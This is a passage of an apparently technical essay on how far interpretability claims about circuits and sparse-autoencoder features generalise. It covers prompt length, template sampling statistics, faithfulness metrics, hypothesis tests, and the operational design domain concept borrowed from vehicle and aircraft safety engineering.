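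Real heads can avoid this dilution by giving irrelevant tokens very low scores. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) presents evidence that predictions often depend on only a few distant tokens. A model trained on windows of 64 tokens predicted text better when it received 128, so it could use the extra text. But this result concerns the model's output, and different heads could produce the same output at different lengths.

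Wang and colleagues' tests with random tokens and longer openings, described earlier, suggest that some heads in the indirect-object circuit don't depend on exact position. However, neither test covered the whole circuit in a long text.

The length of the problem can matter even when the prompt is short. In Sun's addition experiment, problems combining an eight-digit number with a one-digit number fell into a different cluster from those combining it with a two-digit number. A report that gives only the number of tokens would hide this difference.

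### The lengths behind autoencoder features

An autoencoder is trained on a limited range of input lengths, and people may then use its features on much longer inputs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), an OpenAI paper that trained autoencoders on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, used 64-token inputs in all its experiments and found that activations at later positions were harder to reconstruct. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) cut its training text into "fixed-length chunks" with a software library's standard procedure, so readers have to look up the library's default to learn the length.

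| Source | Models | Documented length | Tokens left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* | GPT-2 small, GPT-4 family | 64 tokens throughout | not covered here |
| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | GPT-4o base | 1,024 tokens in training | not covered here |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 1,024 tokens in evaluation; unchanged training details are in the first Gemma Scope report | start, end and padding tokens, in evaluation |
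| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | none in the section on training | activations with extremely large values |

The tokens left out also limit the claim. In *Qwen-Scope*, the extreme activations occur most often at the first token of a sequence in two of the Qwen3 models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the suite doesn't specify the exact threshold for removing extreme activations. Features from these autoencoders may describe the first token poorly, although many heads attend to it.

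Later evaluations can use shorter inputs than the original ones. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares 44 released autoencoders, including some from both Gemma Scope suites, on contexts of 128 tokens. Using the same length for all of them makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how they compare on long documents.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the effect of training length. Its autoencoders learn a number for each feature that reflects how long the feature persists from token to token. For Pythia-160M, training on 32-token sequences gave a median of 0.122 and a 95th percentile of 0.394. With 512-token sequences, the median was 0.151 and the 95th percentile was 0.502. The paper calls these values stable because the differences between features are much larger. That seems reasonable up to 512 tokens, but both values rose by about a quarter, and the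 test didn't go on to the 2,048 tokens that Pythia can read.

To test a circuit or feature on longer inputs, researchers can put unrelated text before the prompt or between the relevant words. Text before the prompt moves it to later positions and adds competing tokens, while text between the relevant words also increases the distance between them. If only the text between the words breaks the mechanism, distance is the likely cause. The added text shouldn't contain names or other words that the circuit or feature responds to, since a failure could then come from the content rather than the length.

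### What to report

The entries below are for an invented study of a circuit in a chat model.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned; full repository name and revision; final checkpoint |
| Training seeds | one, since only one is public; three seeds for the search |
| Precision and tokenizer | bfloat16; tokenizer from the same revision |
| Wrapper | standard chat template, no system prompt, sentence placed in the model's turn |
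| Maximum length | 128K tokens, no extension method |
| Prompt length | 31 to 38 tokens, including the template |
| Measured position | last token; repeated with 500 and 2,000 tokens of unrelated text in front |
| Autoencoder, if used | model and layer it was trained on, training length, tokens left out |
| Other models | same heads tested in the base version: faithfulness 0.71, compared with 0.86 |

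The last row should also say whether the same heads, the same steps, or only the same behaviour carry over. When a study covers several models and tasks, it helps to show which combinations it tested. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined three chat models and five kinds of problem, and reports that roughly 8 of the 15 combinations received the full version of the main test. Without that figure, readers might assume that the result covers all 15. A list of those combinations would be better still, because "roughly 8" leaves some doubt about which ones they are.

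A family name leaves out most of the details that identify a model. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and lists ten repositories under that name, one each for the base and chat versions of five model sizes. Naming conventions vary between families. "Gemma-2-2b" without a suffix is the base model, whereas *Qwen-Scope* lists the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-27B without a suffix and marks the base models with "Base". The two versions are easy to confuse. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* refers to gemma-2-2b as the instruct model in one sentence and as the base model in the next.

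## How far can a sample of prompts support a claim about a whole domain?

Even when a paper names its model, prompts and comparison inputs exactly, its evidence comes from a limited number of runs. What these runs show about the rest of the domain depends on how the researchers chose the inputs. In a few small domains, researchers can use a program to run the model on every input instead of choosing a sample.

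### Domains small enough to check completely

A network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and outputs the remainder after division by 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Given a fixed rule for choosing the comparison inputs, a program can compare a circuit with the network on all of them. It can then calculate the average gap between the two, the share of inputs where the gap exceeds a tolerance, and the largest gap, all without sampling error.

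Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied a larger finite domain. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. This task has 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Running a model on every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations, and the average accuracy across models was 99.92%.

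Gross and colleagues then looked for shorter proofs that use an explanation of how the model works. The head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, and it copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They could therefore check only sequences with at most three different numbers and derive a bound for the rest. The resulting proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31% on average over the 151 models. An even shorter proof guarantees 70.2%.

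A proof of this kind is stricter than the ablations described earlier because it sets the parts of the model left out of the explanation to their most damaging values. It must then treat small unexplained errors in several places as if they combined in the worst possible way. One variant guaranteed only 0.0003% accuracy, although the models were almost perfect.

If we tested 1,000 random inputs and the model got 95.3% right, its true accuracy would probably be within about 1.3 percentage points of that figure, but we could have drawn an unlucky sample. The proof avoids this risk, and it also limits the failure rate when inputs are weighted differently. If at most 4.69% of inputs fail, the failure rate is at most 9.4% under any distribution that makes no input more than twice as likely as before.

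A lower bound of 95.31% on a model's accuracy still allows the model to be wrong on up to 787,000 inputs, and the proof doesn't identify them. The bound also concerns the model's accuracy, not the agreement between a circuit and the model, so it can be used to assess an explanation only indirectly. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), more faithful explanations lead to tighter bounds.

For the same models, a random sample can miss every input made up only of numbers too small to be copied reliably. The copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 6, and in 7⁴ = 2,401 of the sequences all four numbers are smaller than 7. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has an 87% chance of containing none of these sequences.

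Hadad and colleagues found circuits that they proved faithful throughout regions around chosen images, in all 100 batches. These circuits were about the same size as those found by sampling, but they took longer to find.

Ordinary text is far too large a domain to test exhaustively. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which allows more than 10⁶⁵ prompts of 14 tokens. But a set of template prompts can be small enough. The 30 sentence frames and word lists for the indirect-object circuit allow roughly 100 million prompts, which by a rough estimate GPT-2 small could process within a day on one modern graphics processor. Running them all would show how the model behaves on those prompts, but not how it behaves on other sentence frames.

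### Prompts from one template are not independent

Prompts that share a template also share whatever makes that template easy or hard, so each new one adds less information than a prompt from a new template. Survey statisticians measure this with Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values in language models, gives as

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

The design effect is 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of prompts per template and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between templates. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent prompts. For 15 templates with 100 prompts each and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 99 = 50.5, so the 1,500 prompts are as informative as about 30 independent ones (1,500 / 50.5).

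| Templates | Prompts per template | ρ | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,500 | 138 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.5 | 1,500 | 30 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 15,000 | 30 |
| 60 | 25 | 0.5 | 1,500 | 115 |

When ρ is 0.5, using ten times as many prompts per template barely increases the effective sample size, while spreading the original 1,500 prompts over 60 templates nearly quadruples it. Authors can estimate ρ for a circuit score from their results for each template. Circuits can differ between templates, as described earlier, so there is little reason to assume that ρ is zero.

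Suppose faithfulness averages 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If we treat the 1,500 prompts as independent, the 95% margin is about ±0.01. If they are equivalent to only 30 independent prompts, it is about ±0.07. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that wrongly treating prompts as independent is hard to spot because the average stays the same and only the interval shrinks. For most of its statistics, the paper therefore groups each prompt with its paraphrases and all the responses to them, averages within each group, and computes the uncertainty across groups. In one of its test sets, 195 items reduce to 75 groups.

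Even a calculation by group can be too optimistic when there are few groups, as in a study with 15 templates. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for the usual correction and notes that, with 11 to 20 groups, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% give false positives 8 to 12% of the time.

### What 15 successes show

Suppose the circuit passes a fixed criterion, such as a faithfulness of at least 0.8, on each of 15 templates drawn at random from a large population. If the circuit fails on a share p of the population, the chance of seeing no failures in the sample is (1 − p)¹⁵, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.18. So we can say with 95% confidence only that the circuit fails on at most 18% of templates. With one failure among the 15, the bound rises to 28%.

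Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 templates without a failure, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also get 59 when they calculate how many inputs it takes to bound the size of a circuit's errors. With 95% probability, the largest error among 59 independent draws is at least as large as the true 95th percentile. For the 99th percentile, they use the sixth-largest error among 1,049 draws. No finite number of draws gives such a bound on the maximum unless something else limits the errors.

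They also apply the warning about independence to their own data. Their million pairs come from 1,000 clean and 1,000 comparison prompts, so they suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 draws, which gives about 93% confidence in the bound for the 99th percentile.

### Hand-written templates are not a random draw

All of these calculations assume that the templates were chosen at random, but researchers usually write them. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called a similar problem in language experiments the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024), which applies the idea to claims about GPT-4, explains it with two experimenters who compare nouns with verbs. Each chooses some words, tests them on participants and finds a statistically significant difference, but the two differences go in opposite directions. Both results may be right for the words used. The fallacy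 is to generalize to all nouns and verbs when the statistics accounted for variation between participants but not between words.

A circuit study makes this mistake if it computes its uncertainty over names and objects but draws a conclusion about a task. The usual remedy is a statistical model that treats templates as random effects, meaning as a few members of a larger population. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that this is appropriate even if the researcher didn't select the items purely at random, because other items could have taken their place.

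That widens the interval to reflect the differences between templates, but it can't correct for templates that are all unusual in the same way. Wu and colleagues used seven wordings for indirect object identification, and five of them begin with "Then,". A researcher may also drop sentences the model does badly on, or prefer short ones because they are easy to align. The 18% bound then applies to the templates this researcher tends to write. Trott raises the same problem about models, where researchers find it hard to specify the population their sample should represent.

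To get a random draw, a researcher could collect from a named corpus all the sentences in which one named person gives something to another, draw 59 of them at random, and turn each into a template by replacing the names. If the circuit passes on all 59, the 5% bound applies to sentences of that kind in that corpus. The bound wouldn't cover news articles if the corpus contains only novels.

### An average can hide a complete failure

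The choice between the two ways of averaging faithfulness described earlier also affects what a sample can support. Suppose the model's effect Q is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's effect is 4 on the first and 0 on the second. The ratio of the averages is 2 / 2.25 = 0.89, while the average of the ratios is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.50. The circuit recovers none of the model's effect on the second prompt, but this only slightly lowers the ratio of the averages.

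Wu and colleagues prefer the ratio of averages because search methods usually add up each edge's score over all prompts, so this ratio measures what the search was meant to reproduce. They also think a score should be less strict where the model's effect is small, since a small denominator can make a ratio extreme for harmless reasons.

The leniency makes sense if small effects are noise, but if they come from a particular kind of sentence, the circuit could miss that kind entirely and still score 0.89. Reporting results by template or reporting the average absolute gap, which is 0.25 in this example, would show the difference.

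### Are extreme scores on single prompts harmless?

Wu and colleagues measured unfaithfulness, the distance between a faithfulness score and 1. It was about 20 for one subject–verb agreement prompt, although most prompts from the same template scored well. The large score appeared even when they searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, so it was not just the result of averaging a circuit over many prompts. On this prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, and a larger circuit had an unfaithfulness of about 80.

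Wu and colleagues attribute such scores mainly to a small Q in the denominator. The absolute gap between circuit and model, by contrast, tended to grow with Q. On prompts with a larger Q, the most important edges contribute much more and the others only slightly more, so a circuit of fixed size captures a larger share of the behaviour. These trends held for most templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, though many of the correlations were not statistically significant. For some tasks, they left the upper part of each template's range of Q out of the plots of the absolute gap, because on the greater-than task the gap first rises and then falls.

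A ratio of 20 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the circuit's output is far off, but the finding about absolute gaps implies that the larger errors tend to occur where the model shows the behaviour more strongly.

The mismatched places and objects in uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's comparison prompts might explain the misses they measured with KL divergence, but a small Q can't. They also ran the test with prompts that differed only in the names. The mean divergence for the indirect-object circuit fell from 5.15 to 0.59, but the worst pair still had a divergence of nearly 9, more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. On the worst pairs, the circuit gave high probability to the giver's name or a name from the comparison prompt, while the model predicted the right one.

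They also tested a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. Seven of the circuit's ten worst cases used the same comparison prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit often predicted "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain that word. So an apparent failure on some inputs can depend on a single comparison prompt.

In the test with mismatched prompts, six of the ten worst indirect-object pairs involve the romantic objects mentioned earlier, and the other four involve a basketball. The six romantic pairs led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suspect that such objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The gender of the names could also explain the results, because in all ten pairs the right answer is a typically female name, the giver has a typically male one, and the comparison prompt contains only typically male names. Ten cases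 selected for being the worst can't show which explanation is right, but they suggest which prompts to test next.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Wu and colleagues studied circuits found by their own search method, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso tested circuits from earlier papers, so the reassuring results for the new circuits don't extend to the old ones. Extreme ratios are weak evidence against a circuit until someone checks the absolute gap. A large divergence on an ordinary sentence counts strongly against the claim that the circuit works on every input, and one confirmed case refutes it.

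### A match inside the tested domain can fail outside it

Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't help if the explanation fails on a different kind. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to match each closing bracket to its opening one in nested sequences, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. The models were perfect on familiar bracket patterns, nearly as good on new ones, and about 75% right when the nesting was deeper than in training.

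Friedman and colleagues then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends, a common step in interpreting such models. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns but often differed on new ones, which the original still got right. Another simplification, which forced the head to attend to a single token, matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where it did slightly better. An interpretation based on a simplified model can therefore make the real model look either worse or better at generalizing than it is.

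*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* reports a similar gap in larger models trained to complete Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was wider for predictions that require a precise rule than for those that can be made from local context. The paper studies simplified representations rather than circuits, but a circuit is also a simplified version of the model and may fail in the same way.

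*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) suggests that methods that keep only the directions with the most variance can favor features that are easy to compute. In its small example, the easy feature could still be identified perfectly after a network's representations were reduced to two dimensions, but accuracy on the hard feature was at chance with fewer than four. If the familiar inputs rarely require the hard feature, a test on them won't reveal its loss.

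Even an exhaustive check supports a claim only about the domain it covers. The logical function XOR has only four inputs, and a tiny network trained on it can contain several subcircuits that get all four right. These subcircuits may still disagree with the network on noisy inputs, or on inputs such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1). They tend to disagree more if the network was trained without noise. Checking the four exact inputs therefore doesn't show that a subcircuit matches the network on all pairs of numbers.

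### Hypothesis tests and newer proposals

A formal test makes the claim and its error rate explicit. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the model outperform each other about equally often on random prompts.
- Independence: once the circuit is knocked out, the performance of what remains is unrelated to the model's performance.
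- Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary edges.

"Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs" applies three tests to two circuits built into models by hand and four that researchers had found in trained models. The built-in circuits behaved as expected. Among the others, the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed two of the three tests, and the Python documentation circuit passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

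The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outperforms the model, not by how much. With the tolerance that Shi and colleagues used, the circuit may outperform the model on 40 to 60% of prompts. A circuit could therefore pass despite large errors in both directions, or fail because it is always very slightly worse.

Passing is also weak evidence in a small sample, because the test assumes equivalence until the data contradict it. By a binomial calculation, a circuit that wins on 5 of 20 prompts would still pass at the 5% level, whereas one that wins on 50 of 200 would clearly fail. To support a claim of equivalence, a study should start by assuming that the gap exceeds the tolerance and show that the data contradict this assumption.

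Shi and colleagues also offer two flexible tests, which compare the circuit with random ones. Rejecting the null hypothesis in the sufficiency test shows that the circuit is more faithful than, say, 90% of random circuits of the same size. That percentage doesn't measure the share of inputs on which the circuit works. All five tests are defined relative to a given dataset, so none of them checks whether the dataset represents the claimed domain.

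More recent proposals deal with particular sources of error:

| Proposal | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certified Interventional Fidelity | uncertainty estimates that remain valid when researchers check results as they go and decide when to stop | whether the prompts represent the domain |
| Certified Circuits | components that provably stay in the circuit after a limited number of changes to the dataset | new templates that need more changes than that |
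| CIRCUS | how often each edge appears under different analysis settings | how the circuit changes with the prompts |

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses the common practice of scanning many candidate circuits and refining the promising ones. If 20 inadequate circuits each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) runs the circuit search on many random subsamples of a dataset and combines the results. It argues that a circuit that changes when the dataset changes slightly can't be expected to transfer to a different distribution. That is reasonable, but a stable circuit may also fail to transfer, because if the whole dataset uses one template, so does every subsample. *CIRCUS* (2026) sorts edges into those that always appear, those that depend on the settings and those that are probably noise.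 It tested models with one to two billion parameters on short factual prompts.

### Which evidence supports which reading

The three readings of a claim (on average, on most inputs, on every input) need different evidence. The table assumes a fixed model, metric and rule for the comparison inputs.

| Evidence | On average | On most inputs | On every input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the whole domain | yes, exactly | yes, exactly | yes |
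| Compact proof of accuracy | yes, a lower bound for the model's accuracy | yes, for the share of right answers | only if the bound is 100% |
| Proof for a region around chosen inputs | within the region | within the region | within the region |
| Random draw of templates | yes, with an interval computed across templates | yes, with a bound on the share that fail | no, though one failure refutes it |
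| Hand-written templates | for those templates | for those templates | no, though one failure refutes it |
| Search for the worst cases | no | only through percentiles of a random sample | can refute it but not confirm it |

If the templates were drawn at random, the middle column refers to most templates. To extend it to most prompts, a study also needs enough prompts from each template to show how often the circuit fails within that template. Hand-written templates can still make a wider claim plausible, particularly if they differ a lot and someone else wrote them, but the argument depends on a judgement about how similar other sentences are to the templates. A confidence level computed from the templates doesn't account for that judgement.

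In an invented example, researchers who drew their templates at random could write: "On 59 templates drawn at random from sentences about giving in a corpus of novels, the circuit had a faithfulness of at least 0.8 on every template, so with 95% confidence its faithfulness is below 0.8 on at most 5% of such templates." If they had instead written 15 templates by hand and the circuit had reached 0.8 on all of them, they could report 15 out of 15 and print the templates, but they would have to leave out the confidence statement.

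## What can be borrowed from the operational design domains of safety engineering?

A circuit tested on hand-written templates is more likely to work on a new sentence if the sentence is similar to the templates. Readers could more easily judge whether it will work if the claim listed the conditions a sentence has to meet. Engineers who build self-driving cars and aircraft write lists like this. They can't test a vehicle in every situation either, so they specify the conditions under which it should work and call them its operational design domain (ODD).

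### Conditions for a self-driving car

The term "operational design domain" (ODD) comes from the car industry. Its usual definition is in J3016, the SAE International document that sets out levels of driving automation. ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper 2* quotes the 2021 version, which defines an ODD as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including restrictions on environment, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. For example, the ODD of a motorway system might be four-lane divided motorways in dry conditions.

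ISO 34503 (2023) sorts the conditions into three groups and divides each group into attributes. The developer specifies the permitted values for each attribute.

| Group | Attributes include | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | zones, lanes, junctions, road surface | motorways with two or more lanes each way; no roundabouts |
| Environmental conditions | weather, airborne particles, lighting, connectivity | daylight; rainfall up to 5 mm per hour |
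| Dynamic elements | other road users, the vehicle itself | cars and lorries; own speed up to 110 km/h |

Statements in the format can include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another, such as "rain only below 80 km/h". The boundaries should be objective, so "no heavy rain" isn't enough on its own. One of ASAM's examples defines heavy rain as more than 5 mm per hour with droplets over 1 mm across.

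A list of conditions also needs a rule for whatever it leaves out. In what ASAM calls permissive mode, the ODD includes everything the list doesn't mention, and in restrictive mode the ODD excludes everything the list doesn't mention. If a permissive ODD doesn't mention lane width, the system has to handle every width in the vocabulary, though ASAM points out that an ordinary car is unlikely to manage a lane 1.5 metres wide. Circuit papers need such a rule too, because when a paper doesn't mention prompt length, a permissive reader will take the claim to cover a 1,000-token document, while a restrictive reader will apply it only to prompts about as long as the printed examples.

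ISO separates the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions in which someone wants to use the system. It also requires developers to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover. In interpretability, the test scenarios correspond to the tested domain, the ODD to the claimed domain, and the target domain to the inputs a reader wants to apply the finding to. Authors usually can't know a reader's target domain, but if they write out the claimed domain, the reader can compare the two.

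These terms are not fully settled. In *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, Shakeri (2024) criticizes earlier definitions of the ODD for relying on ambiguous terms and causing many misunderstandings. In the ISO standard, one sentence describes the target domain as often larger than the ODD, another describes the ODD as generally expected to be larger, and a third allows either. Interpretability researchers who borrow the terms should define them again.

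### From an aircraft to one of its components

The conditions for a whole aircraft don't automatically apply to each of its systems. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) therefore starts from an operational domain, which covers all foreseeable conditions in which the finished product should do its job. Engineers allocate all or part of this domain to each subsystem as its operational design domain (ODD). If the subsystem uses machine learning, they refine the ODD first for the component that contains the model and the steps before and after it, and then for the model alone.

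In the paper's example, the operational domain is the flight envelope, the combinations of altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) at which the aircraft may fly. A takeoff subsystem covers the low-altitude, low-speed part. Its machine-learning component has to work from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above. There isn't enough takeoff data from below sea level to train a model, so the model's ODD starts at 0 feet, and the component has to handle lower airports in another way. The limits can also prove wrong in use. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so the engineers would have to raise the limit unless they meant to exclude those aircraft.

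Kaakai and colleagues allow a model's operational design domain to be smaller than the whole system's domain, equal to it, or larger for robustness. We can divide a circuit claim into similar layers, with the task as the operational domain and separate conditions for the circuit and for each head. A single scope for the whole indirect-object study, for example, would not show that the extra test on random tokens covered only some of the heads.

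Kaakai and colleagues also sort inputs by where they fall relative to an ODD. The last column of the table applies their categories to an invented claim about indirect object identification. The claim's domain is prompts of 10 to 30 tokens, with 4 to 12 tokens between the two mentions of the repeated name.

| Category | Meaning | Takeoff model | Circuit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | well inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | 18 tokens, 6 between the mentions |
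| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | 30 tokens, 6 between |
| Corner case | several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | 30 tokens, 12 between |
| Outlier | outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | 45 tokens |
| Inlier | appears to be inside because of an error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft | a 45-token prompt that software cut to 30 |
| Novelty | inside by the listed parameters, but an unlisted one matters | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than in the training data | 20 tokens, 6 between, but the other name also occurs twice |

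Novelty inputs are particularly hard to handle because they meet every listed condition. For example, the model makes errors on indirect-object prompts with the added sentence "Mary had a good day", but limits on length and distance would not have excluded those prompts. Adding a condition on how often each name occurs would solve the problem, but someone must first discover that this frequency matters.

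### Conditions for detecting drones

In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) applied this process to a camera system that detects drones entering a protected area. Experts described scenarios, such as a 50 cm drone approaching an urban site from 450 metres away on a clear winter afternoon. The team derived conditions for the system from these scenarios: the intruder has two or four rotors and measures 0.5 to 1 metre, the time is between 6 am and 10 pm, and the light ranges from sunny to slightly cloudy.

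The model receives images, so the team translated these conditions into properties of an image. Objects should cover 20 to 400 square pixels, with 95% of them at 100 or less. They should be spread evenly over the image, and its average brightness should be within a set range. The paper also classes a drone painted green to hide against grass as an edge case, which training and testing must include. It classes distant aeroplanes as outliers because they are hard to tell from drones, and operators can make them rarer by not installing the system near airports.

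Circuit studies make a similar translation, from a description any reader can understand, such as "sentences in which one person gives something to another", to a condition on the model's input, such as "names of one token each". The second depends on the tokenizer, just as a size in pixels depends on the camera. If authors give both, readers can see which part of the task the technical restrictions removed.

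Units are easy to confuse at this step. Belcaid and colleagues treat their dataset as meeting the size condition because almost 95% of the boxes around objects are smaller than 100 × 100 pixels. But a box of that size covers 10,000 square pixels, 25 times the upper limit of 400. The limits were probably meant as side lengths, but as printed, the check doesn't match the specification.

### Inside the domain and in distribution

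The original drone images also failed the condition on position. The ODD permits objects at the centre but requires an even spread of positions, and in 70% of cases the object was in a narrow central area. Belcaid and colleagues were concerned that the model would learn to associate drones with the centre and miss those near the edge. They surrounded each image with background images and took random crops that still contained the object. Together with other additions, this more than tripled the dataset and evened out the positions.

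An input is inside an operational design domain (ODD) if it meets the listed conditions. It is in distribution if inputs like it are reasonably common in the data used for training or testing. A drone at the edge of the image was inside the ODD but rare in the original data. If someone had also collected thousands of images taken at midnight, a midnight image would be in distribution but outside the ODD.

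Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains why engineers need to know how often inputs occur as well as which ones are allowed. A model's probability of failure is

P(failure) = the sum over all inputs x of wrong(x) × P(x)

where wrong(x) is 1 if the model's response to x is incorrect and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs. Suppose a detector misses 5% of drones in the central tenth of the image and 40% of the others. If 70% of drones are in the centre, it misses 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 15.5% of them. If they are spread evenly, it misses 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 36.5%. The permitted positions are the same in both cases.

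Of the three readings of a circuit claim described earlier, "on every input" depends only on where the specification's boundary is, while "on average" and "on most inputs" also depend on the input frequencies. A reader can't tell from the frequencies alone whether a claim is meant to cover an unusual prompt, so a specification needs both the boundary and the frequencies.

A specified distribution can be a cautious assumption rather than a forecast. The drone system's radar would normally point the camera at the drone, putting it near the centre of the image. Belcaid and colleagues considered the radar unreliable and ignored it, so they assumed an even spread of positions. Interpretability researchers who weight their templates equally should likewise say whether they expect those proportions in use or chose them for another reason.

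### A separate domain for the explanation

In *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) give an operational design domain (ODD) to an uncertainty estimator, which indicates how far to trust a neural network's output. The estimator's ODD is usually wider than the network's, because the estimator should also work on inputs the network can't handle. For instance, if a network recognizes pedestrians only in daylight, a useful estimator would report high uncertainty at night.

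An explanation of a model can likewise have a different domain from the model itself. The explanation's domain is often narrower because researchers filter out the prompts the model gets wrong. Someone who wants to use a circuit to predict the model's errors also needs evidence from those prompts.

Sicking and colleagues combine two ways to specify the ODD. They set limits on meaningful properties of the input, such as lighting or the number of people in a traffic scene, and they collect examples that are inside, outside or on the border of the ODD. Comparing the examples with the limits can show that a limit is wrong or missing. Sicking and colleagues regard any ODD for such complex inputs as approximate and incomplete by nature.

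For indirect object identification, the limits might be two different names, one act of giving and at most 30 tokens. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is within these limits. If Alice gives the drink instead, the prompt has three names and is outside them. Adding "Mary had a good day" keeps the prompt within all three limits, but anyone who knows how the circuit works would list it as borderline. This mismatch would show that the limits also need a condition on how often each name occurs.

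### At most two coin flips

Mock, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) give an example with a language model in *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models*. They discuss an earlier study in which the model reads a text about someone flipping a coin and writes out its reasoning before answering whether heads or tails is on top. They interpret the study's task as having an operational design domain of at most two flips, so a text with three flips is outside the domain.

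The number of flips is a useful attribute because readers can determine it without a tokenizer, and it probably affects how hard the problem is. But it doesn't restrict the wording, length or language of the text, so in permissive mode, a 3,000-word story with two flips would be inside the domain.

Mock and colleagues also think it is practically impossible to build an ODD for a foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, because nobody can systematically describe all its possible inputs. Their coin example is about a single task, so it doesn't contradict this. ODDs are therefore more useful for claims about how a model does one task than for a claim that a feature represents deception wherever it occurs.

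### Where the analogy is weaker

Road engineers have a shared vocabulary of conditions to start from, but there is no agreed equivalent for language. *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), from the standards body BSI, gives guidance on using the ISO standard, and version 1.0.0 of ASAM's *OpenODD* (2025) appeared in April 2025. ASAM says that an ODD can be complete only relative to the vocabulary of attributes it uses, and that no such vocabulary is exhaustive. Language also has attributes, such as the ambiguity of a sentence, that lack a standard unit like the one for rainfall. Two teams could therefore describe the same prompts with different attributes, and readers would struggle to compare their claims.

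This is less of a problem for a single task. The experiments described earlier suggest several attributes for indirect object identification, including name order, the number of times each name is mentioned, and word frequency. Researchers who study the same task could share a list of attributes and add to it when they find another that matters.

A more basic difference is that an ODD defines the conditions in which a system may operate, whereas the domain of a claim defines the inputs about which readers may draw conclusions from it. Engineers can retrain the model or restrict where people install the system until the model suits the conditions it runs in. Researchers explaining an existing model can't change it to suit their explanation, and they don't control where readers apply that explanation.

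A car also shouldn't drive itself outside its operational design domain, whereas an interpretability claim may well be true outside the domain it was tested on. ASAM wants every situation to count as either inside or outside, which makes sense for a vehicle that has to determine whether to keep driving itself. For a claim, the inputs outside the domain need to be divided further into those on which the circuit failed and those on which nobody tested it, since only the failures are evidence against a wider claim.

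### Could a detector provide the monitoring?

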